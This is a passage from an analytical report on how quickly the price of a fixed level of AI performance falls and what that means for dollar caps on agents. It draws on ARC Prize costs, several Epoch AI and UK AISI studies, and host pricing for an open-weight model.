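| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | close to $20,000 |
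| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the cost for Sol, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the costs for Astra. For about the price of Sol's run, Astra raised the score from almost nothing to nearly perfect, so in that sense the cost of solving a game fell sharply within two months. A cap of $100 per game would have hidden this drop, because Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the test's 55 games, and none of the twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize published averaged less than $300. ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 per completed game.

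Astra cost less to run when it was set to reason more. With the standard software and no extra reasoning, it scored 35.2% for $49,791, and at maximum effort it scored 62.7% for about half that amount. With OpenAI's memory features, costs also fell with each increase in reasoning effort. A likely reason is that more reasoning lets the model finish a game in fewer moves, and each move costs money. Someone who reduced the reasoning effort to stay under a cap would have reached the cap sooner and scored lower.

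### ARC Prize's own limits

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set an enforced limit on cost but none on compute. By December 2024 the limit was $10,000, or $100 per puzzle on a set of 100. o3's cheaper run ranked first on the leaderboard because it was within the limit, while the expensive run exceeded it many times over. At o1-pro's March 2025 prices, the cheaper run would have cost about $20,000 for the same 100 puzzles and been ineligible.

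ARC Prize did not lower the limit as prices fell. In September 2026, according to its leaderboard page, it still showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets a near-perfect score on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $52, so the limit is now almost 200 times the cost of such a run on that test.

The same sum is too small for ARC-AGI-3. When the cost of testing Opus 4.8 passed $10,000 in June 2026, ARC Prize announced a hard maximum per game for future tests. It also changed its standard prompt then but did not retest six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The later runs of Sol and Astra all cost more than $10,000, and ARC Prize published them anyway, so in practice it has kept the figure but no longer treats it as a firm limit.

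The other limit applies to ARC Prize's competition, where entrants submit their own programs. In June 2026 the leaderboard page listed it as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. By September ARC Prize had replaced that figure with a mention of strict compute constraints, so it is unclear whether the budget had changed. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle.

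Under the rules that ARC Prize set in 2024, competition entries run without internet access, so entrants can't buy tokens from OpenAI or Google. A price cut by either company therefore doesn't let them do more within the competition budget, as it would under a dollar cap on model calls. Entrants gain only when the hardware gets cheaper or faster, or when they find a model that does more with the same hardware.

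## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

The costs on ARC-AGI-1 come from one kind of puzzle, so they can't give a general value for g, the factor by which the price of a fixed level of performance falls each year. Three studies have estimated g on wider sets of tests, with headline results of 9 to 900, 5 to 10, and 13. A fixed cap would buy twice as much after about five weeks if g were 900, or after about five months if g were 5.

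### The price of a token at a fixed score

The oldest of these estimates, from March 2025, is by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. They used six benchmarks, including MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and Chatbot Arena (which rates models by people's votes). For each benchmark, they picked scores that well-known models had reached, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond. They then tracked the lowest price per million tokens among models that scored at least as well, and fitted a trend to the logarithm of that price.

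GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend falls from $53 to $0.08 over the same 21 months, which is the 40-fold annual decline that Cottier and colleagues reported for this score. The two actual prices give an annual decline of about 27-fold. The score is also low, since random guessing gets 25%.

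For other scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The highest rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models and seven months of data from 2024. The lowest price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the yearly rate near 900 assumes the same pace for another five months. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last. Prices fell much more slowly in their longest series, where the lowest price for matching GPT-3's score on MMLU went from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of between 10 and 11 a year.

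Epoch AI has since become more cautious about these figures. In its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain writes that they aren't ideal evidence because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where a longer output is worth paying for. He also thinks they are unusually prone to contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.

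### The cost of running a whole benchmark

A token price says nothing about how many tokens a model needs, and reasoning models need a lot of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs. They took token counts from Epoch AI's test records and multiplied them by the lowest prices that Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025. They did this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and then fitted

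log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t + error,

where t is time in years and logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y)). The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at an unchanged score. With natural logarithms, g is e^(−β₂).

For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues excluded every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a price-conscious buyer would ignore it.

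| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the coding data are compatible with no fall, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone setting a dollar cap, because most caps apply to agents and SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents. The coding costs are also rougher than the others because they include cached tokens, for which Gundlach and colleagues had only current prices.

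Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to see how much of the fall came from better technology. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Among these models, costs fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Computing hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, and dividing that out leaves a factor of roughly 3. The researchers attribute this remainder to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. They attribute the faster fall among proprietary models to competition, which forces sellers to accept thinner margins.

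If the factor of 3 is right, a limit on computation would loosen too, because a system restricted to a fixed number of arithmetic operations per task could do about three times as much work each year as the year before, even if hardware prices never changed. The estimate is fairly uncertain, though. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones, costs on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4.

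### The cheapest way to reach a score since 2023

Emberson and Roodman (September 2026) estimate in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. Their report for Epoch AI covers five benchmarks, with data from 2023 onwards. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, these are GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, the first three tiers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, chess puzzles, and puzzles from unfamiliar games. For each score, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the tokens the model used as well as their price.

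Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing (81.25% correct answers), for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop in price. They call the earlier model o3, although the release date is that of the smaller o3-mini.

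The price in this example fell much faster than the average, since 725-fold in 18 months is about 80-fold a year. One business decision may have caused much of the drop. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for Luna on 30 July 2026. If Roodman and Bye used the lower price, the drop would have been 145-fold without the cut.

The rate varied by test, with costs falling by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. Costs also fell faster for newly reached levels of performance. On average, they fell 66% per quarter when a model had just reached a score for the first time and 32% per quarter two years later, which are equivalent to factors of 75 and 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new capability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. Pplware notes that the report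 doesn't test this explanation, and that only three of the five benchmarks show the slowdown.

Roodman and Bye say their numbers "should not be read as exact". The detailed data cover only three years, and there are several reasonable ways to average them. The evidence that the trend goes back to 2021 is coarser, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes that claim as an extrapolation supported by outside research. Emberson and Roodman also assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Few customers do this, so the price most of them pay falls less than 13-fold a year.

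Nils Lehr, a reader of the summary, objected that AI companies lose money and that investors are paying for part of the price fall. That would matter a great deal for a study of technology, but a dollar cap depends only on the price the customer pays. A subsidised price cut therefore loosens the cap as much as an equal cut from more efficient chips. If the subsidies stopped, the same cap would suddenly buy less.

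### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference between estimates is whether they measure the price of tokens or of tasks. If token prices drop 40-fold in a year and the new models use four times as many tokens per task, a task becomes only ten times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are so far below those of Cottier and colleagues.

The number of tokens needed for a given result can also fall. Denain compares two OpenAI models that scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many tokens but cost about a third as much to run, so its price per token must have been nearly three times as high. Token prices alone would show an increase, even though the same result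 had become cheaper.

Denain's example also poses a problem for capping tokens instead of dollars, because a token cap would have loosened faster. Over those eight months, the number of such runs that a fixed sum could cover tripled, while the number that a fixed quantity of tokens could cover grew more than eightfold.

Studies also differ in whether they follow the cheapest adequate model or a typical one. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their estimate of the yearly price decline went from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 4.7 to 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that many developers had goals other than a cheap score on these tests, such as speed.

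*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows how much the two measures can differ on the same data. It compares models from before 2026 with models from July 2026 onwards, on questions that both groups answered with full credit. The median cost of a full-credit answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, and for a given question it rose, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper. But the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, because cheap models could answer questions that had previously needed expensive ones. Users who move to a cheaper model get the large saving, while those who keep buying the same class of model may find that a cap covers fewer answers than before.

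The rate of decline also depends on which score is held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7 among the lowest. Emberson and Roodman's result on new and old levels of performance is consistent with this, because the highest scores in any period are usually the most recently reached.

Finally, short periods produce extreme yearly rates. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported in the summer of 2026 that Luna had matched the score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship from March, at about a thirteenth of the token price. The newsletter converted this four-month drop to a yearly fall of about 2,000-fold, but told readers to discount that figure because developers train to some extent on public benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues used a later, more settled period than Cottier and colleagues and nearly ten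 times as many models per benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a price index for AI services, likewise finds that the measured speed of the fall depends almost entirely on the method.

### How soon a fixed cap doubles

The table below converts these rates into the time it takes for a fixed cap to buy twice as much, calculated as 12 ln 2 / ln g. The ranges in the last column come from Gundlach and colleagues' 90% intervals. The table also includes an estimate from *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro. The post used Artificial Analysis's cost per task and found that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

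| Source | What it prices | Fall per year | Months until a cap buys twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier) | Tokens, slowest-falling score | 9 times | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI (Cottier) | Tokens, GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | 40 times | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI (Cottier) | Tokens, fastest-falling score | 900 times | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 5.0 (3.4 to 9.3) |
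| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 3.4 (2.6 to 5.0) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 5.4 (2.4 to never) |
| Denain | 27% on FrontierMath, two models | about 5 times | 5.0 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Five benchmarks, average | 13 times | 3.2 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A newly reached score | 75 times | 1.9 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A score two years after a model first reached it | 4.7 times | 5.4 |
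| CatalystNeuro | Artificial Analysis's tasks, one year | 30 times | 2.4 |

The rates for whole tasks are the right ones for setting a dollar cap, because the cap covers every token an agent uses. Apart from the single-year estimate and the newest scores, these rates mostly imply that the price halves every three to five months. To keep buying the same amount after a year, a $10 cap would have to fall to about $2 if the price halves every five months, and to 77 cents at Emberson and Roodman's average rate.

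A cap set for a brand-new capability probably loosens faster at first. If the quarterly price drop slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the capability becomes about 350 times cheaper, compared with 169 times if the price falls by a constant factor of 13 a year. After one quarter at the initial rate, the cap already buys almost three times as much.

None of these rates applies to a cap on one named model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of a proprietary model after its release. Luna is a more recent exception. OpenAI cut its output price to $1.20 per million tokens, from an implied $6. A $1 cap on a run with Luna therefore paid for 167,000 output tokens on 29 July 2026 and 833,000 the next day.

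### The rising cost of the best models

While any given score gets cheaper, the best score available at each date has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks and found that it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They illustrate how both trends can hold with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

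A system under a fixed cap can therefore improve while falling behind the best one. Suppose a run with the record-holding model costs exactly as much as the cap allows. A year later, the same score costs between a fifth and a tenth of the cap, but a run with the new record holder costs 3 to 18 times the cap.

How far progress at constant cost lags behind overall progress depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant cut the yearly gain in scores roughly in half, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits. This result comes from the sample of best-value models. Holding cost constant made no difference among the seven record-setting models, so the figure of one half is shaky. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, tight budgets held progress back much less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, may have raised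 those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the rising costs will be a lasting burden, because newer models achieve more largely by writing longer outputs, which users pay for every time. Denain agrees about the short run but expects the cost of any particular task to fall quickly. In his hypothetical example, the first AI system able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, so a $1,000 cap would block it for about 20 months.

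More recent signs of rising cost are milder. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis's cost per task as $3.14 for Claude Fable 5 and $3.69 for its successor, Fable 5.1, an increase of 18%. Anthropic had cut one of its caching charges by 75% for the new model, but the model's reasoning and answers cost more. A comparison of two consecutive versions of one model provides little evidence of a yearly trend.

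### Cheap models on real work

All of these rates treat two models as equal if they get the same score. Many cheap models are distilled, which means developers train a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Denain says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured price fall might not carry over to real work. He also expects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers distil them. If he is right, the price fall would slow down.

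This can't explain all of the fall in price. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the model and its practical abilities stayed the same. Cheaper hardware and thinner margins also lower prices without changing how a model behaves. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms, a category that includes distillation, account for the largest share of the fall.

In Emberson and Roodman's data, costs fell somewhat faster on mathematics, by 50% to 52% per quarter, than on games, by 39% to 43%. Training for the test may have inflated the mathematics figures somewhat, because developers have probably trained harder for famous mathematics contests than for chess puzzles. But mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers, so real progress may have been faster there too. Even on the games, costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year, about as fast as Gundlach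 and colleagues' overall estimate.

If models do worse on real tasks than on benchmarks, a fixed dollar cap loosens more slowly at first, but the slowdown continues only if the gap keeps growing. Suppose a cheap model matches an older one on a benchmark but needs three attempts at a real task where the older model needed one, and a person or an automated check can tell which attempt succeeded. A 13-fold fall in benchmark cost over a year is then a fall of about 4.3 times in practice, and the amount of work the cap buys takes 5.7 months to double instead of 3.2. If the next year's cheap model also needs three attempts, the cost of real tasks falls by the full 13-fold that year.

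Extra attempts don't always help, because a cheap model may fail the same task every time. It then can't substitute for a more expensive one, and the fixed-capability price doesn't fall until a more reliable cheap model comes out. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, who posts as Mira, expects the cost of a completed and checked task to fall by much less than a factor of 13 a year, because production use also involves retries, automatic checks and a person who signs off the result. Retries and automatic checks by a model count towards a dollar cap, but a person's time doesn't.

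There is little direct evidence on real work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, so there was no price to track yet for work at that standard. The objection claims that distilled models fall further short than large ones with the same scores, but the test doesn't show whether they do.

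For now, a reasonable estimate is that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year for short questions with answers that a program can check. It could fall much more slowly for long agent tasks, but the 13 data points from SWE-bench Verified are too few to show how much more slowly. Someone who wants a cap to keep restraining an agent should still plan for the faster rate, because planning for a slower one could leave the cap too loose to restrain the agent, and a cap that proves too tight can be raised.

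## What a larger budget achieves in UK AI Security Institute tests

How much a price fall helps an agent under a fixed dollar cap depends on how steeply its score rises with more compute. UK AISI measured this in 2026 by letting agents run much longer than most testers do. *More compute, more capability* (2026), the institute's summary of the work, notes that more users can afford larger budgets as the cost per token falls.

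### Seven benchmarks with longer runs

The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the five main benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The other two benchmarks test cyber skills, and their results came from earlier UK AISI runs.

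The budgets counted input and output tokens, and the largest ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation exceeded the model's context window, the software condensed the earlier part. On the main benchmarks, agents could submit an answer, reconsider it and submit another. In one set of runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they got the same neutral reply every time.

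A run counted as a success once the agent gave a correct answer, even if it later changed its answer. To get the score at a smaller budget, the researchers checked which of the long runs had produced a correct answer within that budget.

The table compares the usual budget for each main benchmark, which the researchers worked out from published tests, with the largest one they tried.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain in points |
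|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the ± figures are nearly as large as the gains, so a single model may gain far more or far less than the average.

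Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only slightly, partly because their usual budgets were already large. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with only 37% more tokens, or about 9 points per tenfold increase if the slope holds. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. UK AISI also reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is probably a relative increase, because FrontierMath's gain of 11.7 points is a relative increase of 23%, close to the 22% that the institute gives for mathematics and academic questions. If so, the software scores rose by about 13 points, roughly as much as FrontierMath scores over the same range.

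A cap on a coding agent can therefore fall on either the steep or the flat part of the curve. The paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro capped runs at $2 and 50 turns, while a later leaderboard allowed up to 250 turns. The UK AISI researchers estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, which is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the AI security company Irregular, reports that all ten models tested on 71 short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the score.

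The longest tasks need the most tokens. For the best recent models, raising the budget on the short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The other cyber benchmark is a single task that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a task like that, a dollar cap doesn't produce a finished result until prices fall enough for it to cover the minimum number of tokens.

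### The same cap after a tenfold price fall

Take an agent with a $1 cap on each FrontierMath problem, and suppose its tokens cost $1 per million on average, counting cached input. This price is an assumption, but a plausible one, since UK AISI's cyber runs had a limit of 50 million tokens and all cost less than $60. The cap pays for 1 million tokens, and with that budget the six models solved about 50.8% of the problems on average. If the price falls to 10 cents per million, the same dollar pays for 10 million tokens, and the average score rises to 62.5%:

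s(10 million) − s(1 million) = 62.5 − 50.8 = 11.7 points.

If the curve is straight on a logarithmic scale between those budgets, each halving of the price adds about 3.5 points (11.7 × log₁₀ 2).

The test had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The problems were public, and newer models may have seen them in training. A second tenfold price fall might add less. When agents got no feedback, 94% of the FrontierMath runs ended because the agent kept repeating the same answer, and 6% ran out of tokens. But most of the newer models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

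On HealthBench, the same price fall also raises the budget under a $1 cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but the score rises by at most 0.3 points, because that was the entire gain between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. All six models' scores had leveled off by 16,000 tokens, which cost less than two cents at the original price, so the $1 cap had not limited them.

UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. But it also considers other explanations for the HealthBench result. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the automated grader may not give better answers higher scores, or the agent software may be poorly suited to the test.

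### One long run or ten short ones

HealthBench's flat curve shows the effect of lengthening a single run, but a user can also spend the extra money on separate attempts. To test this, the researchers divided the largest budget on each main benchmark into ten equal parts and counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, same total tokens |
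|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

HealthBench normally gives partial credit, so for this comparison the researchers set a pass mark at the median score. In the $1 example, the cap originally covered one attempt of 1 million tokens, which passed on about half of the questions. After the price fall, it covers ten such attempts, and at least one of them passes on 78% of the questions. The price fall can therefore add 28 points to this pass rate, although it added at most 0.3 points to a single run's score.

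That gain depends on finding the best of the ten answers. The researchers' small pilot suggested that a language model can do much of this selection on some benchmarks. On tasks with no automatic check, common selection methods stopped helping after several hundred attempts, according to work by Brown and colleagues that METR cites.

Splitting a small budget can also leave each run too short to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one.

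On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. The 8.3-point gain is the better guide for tasks whose answers aren't checked automatically.

### Solving new tasks and using fewer tokens

The $1 examples keep the model fixed, but most users get cheaper inference by moving to a newer model, which also changes the score curve. The researchers separated three kinds of change between older and newer models:

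- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

The researchers fitted a regression for each kind of change on each benchmark. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency results converted from logarithms.

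| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Short cyber tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

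The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from greater reach and reliability. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks. The largest reduction was on the short cyber tasks, but it shrinks to about 60% when the comparison covers only tasks that every model could solve.

A dollar cap covers more work when a model uses fewer tokens, just as it does when prices fall. If a new model needs 19% fewer tokens for the same work at the same price per token, the cap covers about 1.2 times as much work. This calculation assumes that input tokens fall by the same proportion, which the researchers did not measure.

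A model with greater reach levels off at a higher score. On the 20-hour cyber task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at what looked like the limit of its ability, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview leveled off at a high score. Cheaper tokens would have helped Sonnet 4.5 little by then. If a dollar cap lets the user switch to the newer model, the user can therefore complete tasks that the older one could not do at any budget in the test. Lowering the cap in line with token prices wouldn't prevent this, because the newer model can do some of those tasks with the same number of tokens.

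Some of the newer models' apparent gain in reach may be a gain in efficiency, because each test stopped at a maximum budget. Suppose an old model needs 40 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 4 million. In a test that stops at 10 million, the task appears to be beyond the old model's reach, although that model could solve it under the same dollar cap if prices fell tenfold. This matters less on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models leveled off early. On TerminalBench and the short cyber tasks, every model was still improving at the largest budget, so the old models might have solved more with a larger one. METR also quotes a separate study of cyber tasks by Folkerts and colleagues, who think newer models have probably improved in both efficiency and skill.

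UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A user who switches to a newer model under the same cap may get worse results on some tasks and better results on others.

Public benchmark results show a similar upward shift. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the ten best models at each level of token use, grouped by the half-year of their release. Scores rose from one period to the next, and the number of tokens at which they peaked generally grew. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period, and the gain per token had no consistent trend. This is weaker evidence about price falls than the UK AISI tests, because it mostly compares different models at different budgets rather than following one model as its budget grows.

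Ruiloba Portilla also gives an example of how a model with a lower price per token can use up a dollar cap faster. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about a tenth as much computation required 1.6 million tokens, while the more heavily trained ones required 111,300. Even at a tenth of the price per token, the less trained models would have cost 1.4 times as much to reach that score.

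### Converting token budgets into dollars

The UK AISI researchers set their limits in tokens, and the cost of a given number of tokens depends on the mix of output, new input and cached input. An agent that rereads a long conversation may use 10 million mostly cached tokens, while ten fresh attempts may need more uncached input and more output for the same total. Condensing the conversation changes the mix again, because the shortened text is new, uncached input. A price cut that applies only to output would loosen a dollar cap by less than the advertised percentage.

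The results also come from one simple agent design, and better software might score higher on the same budget. Counting any correct submission as a success is generous. When the agents got no feedback and the researchers graded only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. A user who gets one final answer for a dollar will probably see a lower score than these curves show.

The researchers found no stated cost cap in 57 of the 61 sources they checked that describe tests on these benchmarks, and no stated token budget in 42. Without either figure, a reader can't tell how much a price fall would change the score.

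UK AISI and Irregular suggest finding a sensible limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. If all of a model's token prices fall by the same factor, its cost per success falls by that factor at every token budget, so the token budget with the lowest cost per success stays the same. For example, if that budget is 5 million tokens and the average price falls from $1 to 10 cents per million, the matching dollar cap falls from $5 to 50 cents. A developer who leaves the cap at $5 lets failing runs continue to 50 million tokens.

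## One model sold at many prices

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example of how much the price of one model can vary. DeepSeek released version 0813 on 12 August 2026, and by late November it was available from 17 hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to a host.

### What $10 buys at each host

The table below gives five hosts' prices per million tokens. Three hosts' prices come from their own pages, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. The other two come from the catalogues of companies that route requests between hosts, Merge's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* for Baseten and Maxim's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* for Together AI.

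The table shows what $10 buys for two mixes of tokens. The first is the usual three parts input to one part output, with no caching. The second is closer to what agents use, with seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output, the ratio in Artificial Analysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The last column shows the average time to finish one task from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, as reported in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

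| Host | Input / output | Cached input | Tokens for $10, no caching | Tokens for $10, mostly cached | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 | $0.022 | 10.1 million | 29.0 million | 21.9 min |
| DeepSeek, peak | $1.32 / $3.96 | $0.044 | 5.1 million | 14.5 million | 21.9 min |
| DeepInfra | $1.30 / $2.60 | $0.10 | 6.2 million | 16.9 million | – |
| Baseten | $1.32 / $3.96 | $0.132 | 5.1 million | 13.3 million | 14.4 min |
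| Doubleword, realtime | $1.32 / $3.96 | $0.13 | 5.1 million | 13.3 million | – |
| Together AI | $1.32 / $3.96 | – | 5.1 million | – | – |

Most of these hosts charge DeepSeek's peak price, but on 28 November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* listed 21 standard offers with blended prices from $0.87 to $2.97 per million tokens. A $10 cap therefore covered 11.5 million tokens from the cheapest host and 3.4 million from the most expensive, which sold a fast version of the model.

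The cheapest host also depends on the job. One offer on OpenRouter charged 10 cents per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens, while another charged 58 cents and $1.74. A job that reads a million new tokens and writes 10,000 costs 15 cents with the first and 60 cents with the second. A job that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 100,000 costs 50 cents with the first and 18 cents with the second.

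Artificial Analysis's cost per task accounts for the mix. Among the eight hosts it tests, an average task costs $1.77 at DeepSeek, $1.85 at Nebius and $1.86 at Novita. The most expensive host costs 2.8 times as much as the cheapest, or about $5 per task. Elsewhere, the same comparison names GMI as the most competitive host on price. A cap of $3 per task would cover the average task at the cheaper hosts but stop it well before the end at the most expensive.

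The range is even wider for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis found that its cost per task varied by a factor of 10.5 across 15 hosts, from 7 cents at CoreWeave to about 76 cents. A ten-cent cap would cover an average task at CoreWeave or DeepInfra but not at Novita, where the average task cost 12 cents.

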